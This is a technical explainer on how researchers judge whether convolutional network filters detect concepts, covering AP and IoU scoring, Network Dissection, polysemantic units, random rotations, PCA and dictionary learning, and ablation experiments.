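Suppose 200 of 12,000 boxed objects are buses, half facing the camera and half side-on. One filter responds to every front view of a bus and to nothing else. A second filter does the same for side views. For the label "bus", each filter has perfect precision up to a recall of one half, and beyond that its ranking is random. The table shows the approximate AP for three labels.

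| Label | Front-view filter | Side-view filter | Larger of the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Bus, front view | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Bus, side view | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each filter perfectly detects something with a simple name, though neither qualifies as a bus detector. A linear classifier that adds their responses also reaches an AP of 1 for "bus", so two filters are enough to detect the class.

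Testing with a label for front views can distinguish the front-view filter from one that merely responds somewhat more to buses than to other things, which testing with the class label cannot do. But if any label is allowed, every filter is a perfect detector of "whatever excites this filter". A match with a new label is therefore evidence only if people can apply the label to pictures without knowing how the filter responds.

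A real case resembles the bus example. In *Discovering Internal Representations from Object-CNNs Using Population Encoding*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used single filters of the network VGG-16 to find seven marked points on cars, such as wheels and headlights. The best filter for each point had an AP of 0.38 on average. When they sorted the cars into five viewpoints and tested each group separately, the average rose to 0.58, and the AP for rear lights rose from 0.19 to 0.59. Some of this gain is artificial, because they reported only the best of the five viewpoints for each point. Sorting also removes distractors, since pictures of the backs of cars contain few headlights to confuse with rear lights. Still, a gain this large suggests that many of the filters depend on viewpoint.

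### Objects in a network trained on scenes

A network can also develop detectors for things that are not among its training labels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, but not with objects. They named the units using the top-60 test, in which people judge the images that activate a unit most.

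Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (after pooling), 141 appeared to detect objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp unit preferred a particular type of lamp, and the people units differed in the size or activity of the people they responded to. A single lamp unit would therefore miss many lamps, as the front-view filter misses half the buses. A bed unit would also be an imperfect detector of the scene label "bedroom", because a photograph of a bedroom may not show the bed.

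Zhou and colleagues compared two explanations for why the network had units for these objects and not others. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a separate collection of scene photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative object. The network thus seems to have developed units mainly for objects that help to tell scenes apart. When the researchers removed as much as they could from bedroom photographs without changing the network's classification, the bed remained in 87% of them.

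The images that activate a unit most strongly are weak evidence on their own of what it detects. Zhou and colleagues also tested units on fully labeled photographs and reported that many outlined their objects well. The other 115 units did not detect objects, and the researchers could not say whether these represented textures or parts, or had not finished learning.

### Parts of objects

Filters in an object classifier might detect parts of objects instead of whole objects. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested this with 105 labeled parts, such as wheels, heads and tails, from 16 PASCAL classes. They used a version of AlexNet trained to detect objects. Each peak in a filter's activation map counted as a detection, which was correct if its box overlapped the part's true box enough.

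The best conv-5 filter for each part had a mean AP of only 6.1 out of 100. This figure is misleadingly low, because a conv-5 filter responds to a large square region, and the box around that region fits few parts well. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained a small linear model for each filter and part to adjust the box's position and shape, which raised the mean AP to 19.0.

They also searched for combinations of filters with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best candidates. Each combination's detections were all those made by its filters. The chosen combinations averaged about 19 filters and had a mean AP of 24.2. Using all 256 filters gave only 9.2, because irrelevant filters added false alarms. Using the same number of individually best filters gave 18.8, slightly less than the single best filter alone, because these filters often detected the same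 versions of a part. More than half the filters in the chosen combinations were not among the individually best ones.

The averages hide large differences between parts. All the scores below include the box adjustment.

| Part | Best filter in the first layer | Best filter in conv-5 | Best combination in conv-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73 | 81 | 87 |
| Cow torso | 43 | 65 | 79 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14 | 57 | 63 |
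| Person's head | 7 | 58 | 58 |
| Cow head | 13 | 25 | 42 |
| Cat's eye | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The first column shows the scores for first-layer filters, which respond to tiny patterns such as edges and cannot recognize a cow's torso. Their AP for torsos was zero without the box adjustment, but one of them reached 43 with it, presumably because the torso fills much of the cropped picture and the linear model learned where it usually is. The high scores for torsos and bottle bodies are therefore weak evidence of part detectors. The scores for bicycle wheels and human heads are much better evidence, since first-layer filters do badly on them. For heads, the search could not improve on a single filter.

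The number of parts the network can be said to detect depends on the standard. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted 34 of the 105 parts if the best combination of filters had to reach an AP of 30, and 71 if it only had to find more than half the examples, regardless of false alarms. When people judged each filter's ten strongest responses for each object class, 59 of the parts had a filter. These conditions were lenient because the test pictures came from the network's own training set.

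People also named 29 parts that the collection had no labels for, including bicycle spokes and the bellies of several animals. For four animals, the labels included "torso" but people chose narrower names such as "back" or "belly". A filter for bellies would get a mediocre score for "torso" because the annotators drew the boundary elsewhere. But missing labels cannot explain all the filters. For an average object class, people linked 7% of the filters to a part, 3% to the background and 10% to other things, such as colors, textures or groups of parts. They found no consistent theme in most of the others.

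Wang and colleagues looked for object parts in the combined responses of VGG-16's filters, rather than in single filters. At each position in a picture, the filters produce a list of responses, one per filter. The researchers grouped similar lists into clusters and used the distance from a cluster's center as a detection score. For the marked points on cars, the best clusters had an average AP of 0.48, against 0.38 for the best single filters. The clusters also did better on bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains, and equally well on airplanes.

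This supports the idea that parts correspond to patterns across filters, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers made the car clusters from pictures of cars, whereas the filters were shared across 1,000 classes. The clusters' advantage also depended on rescaling every list of responses to the same length. Without rescaling, they reached only 0.35 on cars, slightly below the single filters. Some clusters with low AP contained very similar image patches, such as horizontal structures on cars, that the collection had no label for. A pattern across many filters, like a single filter, can therefore score low because the label for what it detects is missing.

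### Network Dissection

Using many more labels reduces the problem of missing ones. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared every filter with the 1,197 concepts in BRODEN, the collection that Fong and Vedaldi later used. Most of these concepts have labels for individual pixels.

1. For each filter, find the threshold that its responses exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
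2. Enlarge the filter's activation map to the size of the picture and mark every pixel above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry the concept's label:

   IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one, with each number summed over the pictures. The filter is assigned the concept with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

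An IoU of 1 means that the two sets are identical. To see how lenient 0.04 is, we can write the IoU in terms of precision P and recall R, both now measured in pixels:

IoU = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1).

If precision and recall are equal, an IoU of 0.04 requires each to be 0.077. A filter can therefore pass as a lamp detector even though 92% of the pixels it marks are not lamps and it misses 92% of the lamp pixels. An IoU of 0.04 is still well above chance, since random marking gives about 0.0025 if the filter and the concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels.

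The fixed threshold partly justifies the low IoU cutoff. If a filter marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept fills 10% of them, the IoU is at most about 0.05, even if every marked pixel is correct. IoU thus depends on how much of the collection a concept covers, much as AP depends on prevalence. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to showing that a particular filter is a good detector.

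To check the labels, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, asked people to describe the image patches that most excited each filter in the scene-trained AlexNet. They then counted the filters with an agreed description. The kinds in the table come from these human descriptions.

| Kind of description | First layer (96 filters) | Third layer (384 filters) | Conv-5 (256 filters) |
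|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 36 | 44 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 64 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 109 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 15 | 21 |
| None agreed | 39 | 137 | 62 |

For the 194 conv-5 filters with an agreed description, people accepted the automatic label in 71% of cases and the human description in 91%. They accepted automatic labels more often for objects (75%) than for textures (39%). Some disagreements were about vocabulary, as when people described a filter as responding to horizontal lines but its automatic label was "crosswalk". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that detects something people can recognize will score poorly if BRODEN has no label for that thing.

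Larger networks had better detectors. The best units for buses and airplanes in two of them, ResNet and DenseNet, had an IoU above 0.25, which corresponds to a precision and recall of at least 0.4 if the two are equal. (Bau and colleagues also used the method to compare single filters with rotated directions.)

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each filter, even if several concepts pass the cutoff, so it can hide polysemantic units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

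A filter that responds to more than one class can look better or worse depending on which label is tested. For example, a filter that responded equally to all 358 cats and all 1,201 cars in the PASCAL test set, and to nothing else, would have an AP of about 0.77 for "car" but only 0.23 for "cat", because there are more cars. It might pass as a fairly good car detector that makes a few mistakes, although it responds just as strongly to cats.

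It is hard to prove that the things a unit responds to are unrelated. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter that responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats, and suggested that these might share some property that people don't notice. All three touch the ground, for instance. Olah and colleagues reject this kind of explanation for the InceptionV1 unit. Images made to excite it show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common shape.

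Synthetic images may also show only one facet of a unit, according to *Feature Visualization*, an article on how to produce them. It recommends looking at real images from across the unit's whole range of responses as well.

An unexpected response can mean that a unit's label is too narrow rather than that the unit is polysemantic. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a conv-5 unit that also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion, although the nine images that activate it most strongly all show human faces. "Human face" is too narrow here, and "face" may be right.

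### Descriptions that combine concepts

A filter that fits no single label may fit a combination of labels. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to descriptions with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They started with single concepts and added one at a time, up to ten per description, keeping the ten descriptions with the highest IoU at each step.

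They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One unit labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and this broader description raised its IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.

Mu and Andreas then examined the descriptions of 128 randomly chosen units by hand.

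| Type of unit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts | 50 | Different kinds of towers |
| A common visual feature behind apparently unrelated concepts | 28 | Cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of one concept | 10 | Water that is not blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts (polysemantic) | 40 | |

The cradle, the bus and the fire escape all have vertical rails, which BRODEN does not label. This unit would look polysemantic from the labels alone, and a person had to identify what the three had in common. The 31% share of polysemantic units therefore depends on the researchers' judgment as well as on the network.

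Longer descriptions also have an unfair advantage, because adding a concept with OR can make almost any set of pixels easier to match, and because Mu and Andreas chose the descriptions for their high IoU on the same collection. Even so, an average IoU of 0.099 corresponds to a precision and recall of only 0.18 if the two are equal. The search may explain some of this gap, since it keeps only ten candidates at each step and can miss the best description. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a search that always finds it.

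### What weaker responses reveal

Both methods use only the top 0.5% of a filter's responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead divided a unit's responses into several ranges and found a separate logical description for each.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, used weighted sums, which can cover all levels of response in a single description. They predict a unit's response to a picture x as

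s(x) = Σ wᵢ · P(cᵢ | x),

where P(cᵢ | x) is the estimated probability that the picture shows concept cᵢ and wᵢ is the concept's weight. A concept with a large weight accounts for strong responses, and one with a small weight for weaker responses. Each description contains at most ten concepts.

One unit in the last block of ResNet50 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the images that activated it most identified the snow but not the dogs.

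AP can also miss such a second role, because a polysemantic unit can have a perfect AP for one label. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 for each of 200 snow scenes, 1 for each of 400 dogs and 0 for everything else. Its AP for snow is 1, although two-thirds of the pictures that activate it show dogs. Its AP for dogs is only about 0.45, because all the snow scenes rank above them.

Oikarinen and Weng tested whether weaker responses affect ResNet50's performance. They silenced each unit in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and its error on the correct label changed for each of 50,000 pictures.

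| Pictures with the strongest responses | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 pictures) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Pictures in the top 0.2% each matter about eight times as much as an average picture, but they are so few that almost all of the effect comes from other pictures. The total effect counts harmful and helpful changes alike, so it does not show that every weak response carries useful information, and some may be noise that happens to affect the output.

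Even weighted sums leave much of a unit's response unexplained. For ResNet50, the predicted responses to new pictures had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, which corresponds to about a seventh of the variation. Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much the network's output changed when they replaced each unit's real responses with the predicted ones. It changed only about 7% less than when they replaced every response with the unit's average.

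## Are single filters better units of description than other directions in a layer?

Mu and Andreas combined several labels to describe one filter. Researchers can also combine several filters and test the mixture against one label, as they would a single filter. If arbitrary mixtures did as well as single filters, a result such as "filter 17 detects lamps" would be no reason to pay special attention to filter 17. In tests so far, single filters match recognizable concepts much better than random mixtures do. But people find single filters harder to interpret than mixtures that an algorithm has learned from the network's responses.

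### What is a direction?

At any position in a picture, the 256 filters of conv-5 give 256 numbers. We can treat these as a point x in a space with 256 axes, one per filter. A direction in this space is a list of 256 weights v, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and the response along it is

v · x = Σ vᵢxᵢ.

A single filter is a direction with a weight of 1 on that filter and 0 on the rest. The weights of a linear classifier also define a direction if we ignore their scale. AP, IoU and displays of top images therefore work for any direction, including single filters.

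A direction can separate a class from the others even when no single unit does. In the rotated code for cats, dogs, cars and buses, no unit separated cats from the other classes, but the direction with a weight of ½ on all four units did.

Many researchers came to prefer directions to single neurons partly because, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains, neurons are often polysemantic, while methods that search for a few important directions can often find ones that encode a single feature.

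### Random directions that look meaningful

The first well-known comparison suggested that filters have no advantage over random directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared hidden units with random directions in a small network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. They collected the images with the largest responses for each unit and each random direction, then looked at both sets. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit, and the researchers concluded that there was "no distinction" between the two.

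They had judged only the top images, and only by eye. This is weak evidence, because almost any direction can have top images that look alike. For two pictures with responses x and x′, the difference between their scores along a direction is limited:

|v · x − v · x′| ≤ ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two points. If the layer responds similarly to similar photographs, those photographs get similar scores along every direction. Whichever photograph ranks first, others like it will tend to be close behind. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

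### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with labels instead of visual impressions. They reasoned that if interpretable concepts lie along most directions, replacing the filters with random directions should change which concepts they find but not how many. If training aligns concepts with single filters, they should find fewer.

Network Dissection used the 256 conv-5 filters of an AlexNet trained on scenes. A random rotation Q turned each list of filter responses x into a new list Qx, so each new "unit" was a random mixture of all 256 filters, at right angles to the other mixtures. The paper then scored these mixtures against the BRODEN concepts with the same IoU cutoff as for filters, and counted how many concepts had at least one detector.

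The rotated layer had 80% fewer detectors than the original. When Bau and colleagues tried partial rotations, the count decreased as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later applied ten full rotations to each of two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on a different collection of scenes and one on ImageNet. The count fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which had more detectors before rotation.

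A short calculation shows why random mixtures do so badly. The 256 squared weights of a direction add up to 1, so a typical weight in a random direction is about 1/16, or 0.06. If the filters' responses were independent and equally variable, the correlation between a direction and a filter would equal the filter's weight in that direction. Even the best of the 256 rotated directions would then correlate at only about 0.18 with a given lamp filter. Real filters are not independent, so a random direction can pick up a concept from several related filters at once. This and the lenient IoU cutoff may partly explain why a fifth of the count survived.

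Rotation does not destroy any information. Later layers can undo it, just as a linear probe can, so the rotated network can still compute the same function. Zhou and colleagues checked that ordinary training can also find weights that suit the rotated responses. They took a network that was 50.3% accurate, kept its convolutional layers fixed and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original responses and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

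The filter axes are special, but the network could be just as accurate without them. High accuracy, whether of a whole network or of a linear probe, is therefore not evidence that the network has single-unit detectors.

The number of detectors can also fall without an artificial rotation. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of AlexNet with batch normalization, a technique that rescales each unit's responses to make training faster. This version was slightly more accurate than the standard one (50.5% against 50.0%) but had far fewer detectors. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, though they did not test this.

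The rotated layer also helps explain the 2013 result. One random mixture seemed to detect heads, and the image patches that activated it most looked highly consistent, but its IoU for heads over the whole collection was lower than the best single filter's.

Random directions are a weak baseline for judging single filters. If some arrangement of axes matched the concepts better than the filters do, a random rotation would almost certainly miss it, because a rotation of 256 axes has 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 independent angles. Finding it requires an algorithm that learns directions from the network's responses.

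### Principal components

Principal component analysis is the simplest such algorithm. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's responses vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all earlier ones. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used three tests to compare principal components with neurons, which here include convolutional filters, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

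In fc-6, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, while it took 2,782 of the 4,096 single neurons to account for the same share. The method chooses components to capture as much variance as possible, so they must do at least as well as neurons on this test, and only the size of the gap is informative.

If fc-6 had one on-off unit for each of 1,000 equally common classes, reaching 80% of the variance would take about 800 units or about 800 components, so the components would have no advantage. With four copies of each unit, it would take about 3,200 units but still about 800 components. The count of 42 is far below either figure, which suggests that the neurons of fc-6 vary together in a few broad patterns. But the researchers recorded the responses before rectification, so their figure includes differences between negative values, which the next layer never receives. Units that look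 like class detectors after rectification might still vary together below zero.

Variance is also a poor way to find detectors of rare things. An on-off unit that is active for a share p of the images has a variance of p(1 − p). In the AlexNet study by Gale and colleagues, one image in 581 showed a monarch, so a perfect monarch detector would have a variance of 0.0017. A unit that is active for half of all images would have a variance of 0.25, about 145 times as much. Ranking neurons by variance would therefore put a grandmother cell for monarchs near the bottom.

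Dey and colleagues removed components or neurons from a layer one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and measured the network's accuracy. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed components. This confirms that the network depends on these directions, but not that each component corresponds to something recognizable. Also, removing 42 components takes away much more of the layer's variation than removing 42 neurons.

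In a user study, 22 participants saw two rows of pictures for each component or neuron. One row was ordered from low to high along that direction, and the other showed the same pictures in random order. Participants had to choose the row that changed coherently. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The difference was largest in conv-2 and the first two fully connected layers, and smaller in conv-5, where Agrawal and colleagues had looked for grandmother cells.

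Dey and colleagues' method of selecting pictures may have put neurons at a disadvantage. They chose points along each direction and found the image patches whose whole-layer responses were closest to each point. A component with a large share of the variance strongly affects which patches are closest, but a single neuron among thousands has little effect, so the patches chosen for it may differ mainly in other ways.

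A component could also pass the user study by changing gradually, for example from fur to metal, without detecting any class. In an earlier study, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) noted that the two ends of a component represent opposite concepts, while the middle represents the average response.

In the same study, Dey and colleagues built an artificial set of filters for striped patterns that varied in stripe width, stripe angle, and the order of light and dark. Principal components recovered the width and the order but missed the angle. Independent component analysis, a related method, recovered all three. Dey and colleagues suggest that principal components failed because they have to be perpendicular to one another, which the properties of pictures need not be.

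### Dictionary elements

Dictionary learning does not require directions to be at right angles. It describes each response of a layer as a sum of a few learned directions, called dictionary elements. Sparse autoencoders are one such method, and non-negative matrix factorization is another. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used the latter and tested whether people found the elements easier to interpret than neurons.

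The method starts with a table A that has one row per picture and one column per neuron, and approximates it as

A ≈ ZDᵀ.

Each column of D is a dictionary element, with one weight per neuron, and Z records how strongly each element is present in each picture. Neither D nor Z may contain negative numbers, so elements can only add to one another. This suits rectified responses, which are never negative.

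The experiments used the convolutional networks ResNet50 and VGG16, and went as follows.

1. Colin and colleagues took 80 neurons from each network, spread over many layers.
2. For each neuron, they found the 300 images that excited it most and learned ten dictionary elements from the whole layer's responses to those images.
3. Of the ten, they kept the element that was most often the strongest in the 300 images.
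4. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited the neuron or the element, and nine contrasting images. They then decided which of two further images belonged with the first nine.

If a neuron responded to both cats and cars, its nine images would mix the two, and participants might not know what to look for. The factorization could separate them, with one element for cats alone. Participants guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

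| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched contrast images | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched contrast images | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people, and 392 completed the experiments successfully. The advantage of the dictionary elements was statistically significant in all three experiments. If we assume that participants either recognize the pattern and answer correctly, or guess, then an accuracy of a means that they recognized the pattern in a fraction 2a − 1 of the trials. In the second experiment, this gives 52% for neurons and 70% for dictionary elements. For VGG16, it gives 54% and 63%.

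Colin and colleagues designed the second experiment to correct a flaw they had noticed in the first. Participants could often answer correctly by comparing the kinds of object in the images, without finding the pattern that excited the neuron. In one trial, for example, the contrasting images showed monkeys, so it was obvious that the neuron did not detect monkeys but hard to tell what it did detect. The researchers therefore chose contrasting images with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly exciting ones, or closely related labels. The gap between neurons and elements grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. After looking through the trials, the researchers judged that they had only partly corrected the flaw.

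Accuracy for dictionary elements rose with layer depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. For neurons, the correlations were weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests. So the elements' advantage was greatest in the deeper layers, where one would expect detectors for whole objects.

Like the 2013 test, this test measures only whether the top images look coherent, which is the main limitation of both. The nine images came from the 150 that most excited a neuron or element.

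The design also compared each neuron with a direction tailored to it, because the ten dictionary elements came from that neuron's own 300 images. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that future work should test dictionaries learned from a layer's responses in general, and they note that they tested only two networks.

### How far are the learned directions from the filters?

Colin and colleagues also measured how closely the dictionary elements lined up with single neurons. For an element d in a layer of p neurons, the axis-alignment score is

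H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. An element that uses only one neuron scores 1. An element that gives all neurons equal weight scores 0.

The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, an element with equal weights on 100 of them and none on the others would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on 86 would score 0.45. A direction with random weights scores about 0.2. By this measure, the elements are more concentrated than random directions but very far from single neurons.

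Colin and colleagues interpret ResNet50's lower score as a sign of greater superposition. The score is compatible with that, but a low score shows only that the elements are spread over many neurons, which can happen even when there are no more features than neurons. For example, a rotated one-hot code with four features in four units would score 0. The method itself may also spread out the weights, because an element learned from 300 similar images can include any neuron that those images tend to activate.

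ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally easy to interpret when judged by their neurons, but ResNet50 was significantly easier to interpret when judged by dictionary elements. Rankings that count only single-unit detectors, such as those from Network Dissection, could therefore miss such differences between networks.

### Better than random and worse than learned

These results are consistent with each other if concepts lie closer to the filter axes than to typical directions, but not exactly on them. Suppose the best direction for lamps in a layer of 256 filters has a weight of 0.6 on filter 17 and 0.068 on each of 138 other filters. Its axis-alignment is 0.40, the same as the average in ResNet50. We can calculate how well other directions would match it if we again assume that the filters' responses are independent and equally variable.

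| Direction | Correlation with the best direction for lamps |
|---|---|
| A typical random direction | 0.06 |
| The best of 256 random directions | About 0.18 |
| Filter 17 | 0.60 |
| A learned direction, if learning succeeds | 1 |

Filter 17 detects lamps far better than any direction that a random rotation is likely to produce, so rotating this layer would remove most of its single-filter lamp detection. But the filter shares only 36% of its variance with the best direction, and a good learning method could find a considerably better one than the filter. Fong and Vedaldi likewise got large gains in segmentation by combining filters.

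If a filter in the single-filter tests of 2014 has a high AP for bicycles, the result is informative about that filter, because we know from the rotation experiment that a random mixture of filters would probably not do as well. But if no filter has a high AP for sofas, another direction in the layer may still detect them well.

Even a good direction doesn't fully describe a layer's responses, because the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that scaling the responses up or down, which leaves their direction unchanged, can switch neurons in later layers on or off.

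### New arguments for neurons in 2026

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after several changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Such a neuron would be interpretable but have a low AP for any single kind of car.

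In 2020, Cammarata helped describe the InceptionV1 unit for cat faces and car fronts as having no common theme. He now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

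Most of the new evidence comes from language models, which have a different architecture, so it doesn't settle what conv-5 filters do. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one such model have one main function if positive and negative responses count separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons could account almost completely for how a model matches verbs to their subjects. Doing the same with sparse autoencoder features took at least as many features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

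The number of neurons a model needs also depends on its size. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in part of a language model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep their error within the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In one family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per word or word fragment as the smallest.

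Learned directions still have an advantage in detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

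## Does the network rely on its most selective filters?

Correlational scores such as AP and IoU measure which pictures make a filter respond, but not what later layers do with the response. A filter could respond to every cat and nothing else, yet have no effect on the network's answer because the next layer gives it a weight of zero. To find out whether a network uses a filter, researchers use ablation, which means silencing the filter and testing what the network can no longer do, much as the surgeon in Lettvin's story did with his patient.

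### How to silence a filter

An ablation experiment on a single filter usually has four steps.

1. Measure the trained network's accuracy on a set of test pictures.
2. Replace every number in the filter's activation map with a constant, either zero or the filter's average response.
3. Run the same pictures through the network again, without retraining it.
4. Compare the accuracy before and after, both overall and for each class.

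A large drop in accuracy after a filter is removed means that the network depends on that filter. A small drop is harder to interpret, because another filter may do the same job. Suppose two filters each give 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and the network answers "cat" whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either filter alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the network miss every cat. With such duplicates, a layer could consist entirely of grandmother cells and show no damage when they are removed one at a time. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) also concludes, from an idealized mathematical model, that a component may be important even if removing it does no harm.

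The choice of constant can also make the results misleading. Suppose a filter gives 5 for every picture, and the next layer has learned to subtract 5. The filter carries no information, but setting it to zero shifts the next layer's sums far outside their normal range and could ruin the network's accuracy. Setting it to its average, 5, would change nothing. Zero may be the better choice for a filter that gives 10 for 2% of pictures and 0 for the rest, because zero is its usual response and it never produces its average, 0.2.

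In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed more and more filters from convolutional networks, either by setting each filter's output to zero or by replacing it with its average. Zeroing did significantly less damage, so they used it in their other experiments. This would make sense if many of the filters were silent most of the time, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

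### Selective units did no more damage

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends most on its most selective units. They used a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They gave each unit a CCMAS score for its favorite class, then removed the unit and measured how much the network's loss (the error that training minimizes) rose on test pictures.

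The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. It would be close to 1 if the most selective units mattered most. In the CIFAR-10 network, removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective filters was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Some of the negative correlation may come from pooling the layers, since deeper filters were more selective and removing them did less damage. In a layer-by-layer analysis, the negative relationship came mainly from the early layers, and selectivity was unrelated to damage in later layers.

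Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels were more sensitive to the loss of units than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, the five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. They concluded that highly selective units might harm a network, and that methods that interpret such units "may be misleading". They noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not features, so their results do not directly concern a filter for wheels.

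Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity with CCMAS, which weakens their conclusion. Gale and colleagues found that CCMAS gives misleadingly high estimates of selectivity, so removing units with high scores is a poor test of whether class detectors matter. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, but that measure doesn't single out class detectors either, because units that carry information about several classes can also score well.

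### How an average hides the damage

Overall accuracy can hide serious damage to a single class. The ImageNet validation set has 1,000 classes with 50 pictures each. The table compares two imaginary filters.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost without the filter | 40 points in one class, none in the others | 0.1 points in an average class |
| Additional mistakes among 50,000 pictures | 20 | 50 |
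| Loss of overall accuracy | 0.04 points | 0.1 points |

Judged by overall accuracy, filter B is two and a half times as important as filter A, although no class depends much on filter B. If there were only ten classes, losing filter A would lower overall accuracy by 4 points. The averaging problem is therefore much smaller for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than for ImageNet. If the CIFAR-10 network had relied on one irreplaceable detector per class, removing one could have lowered overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which would have been hard to miss.

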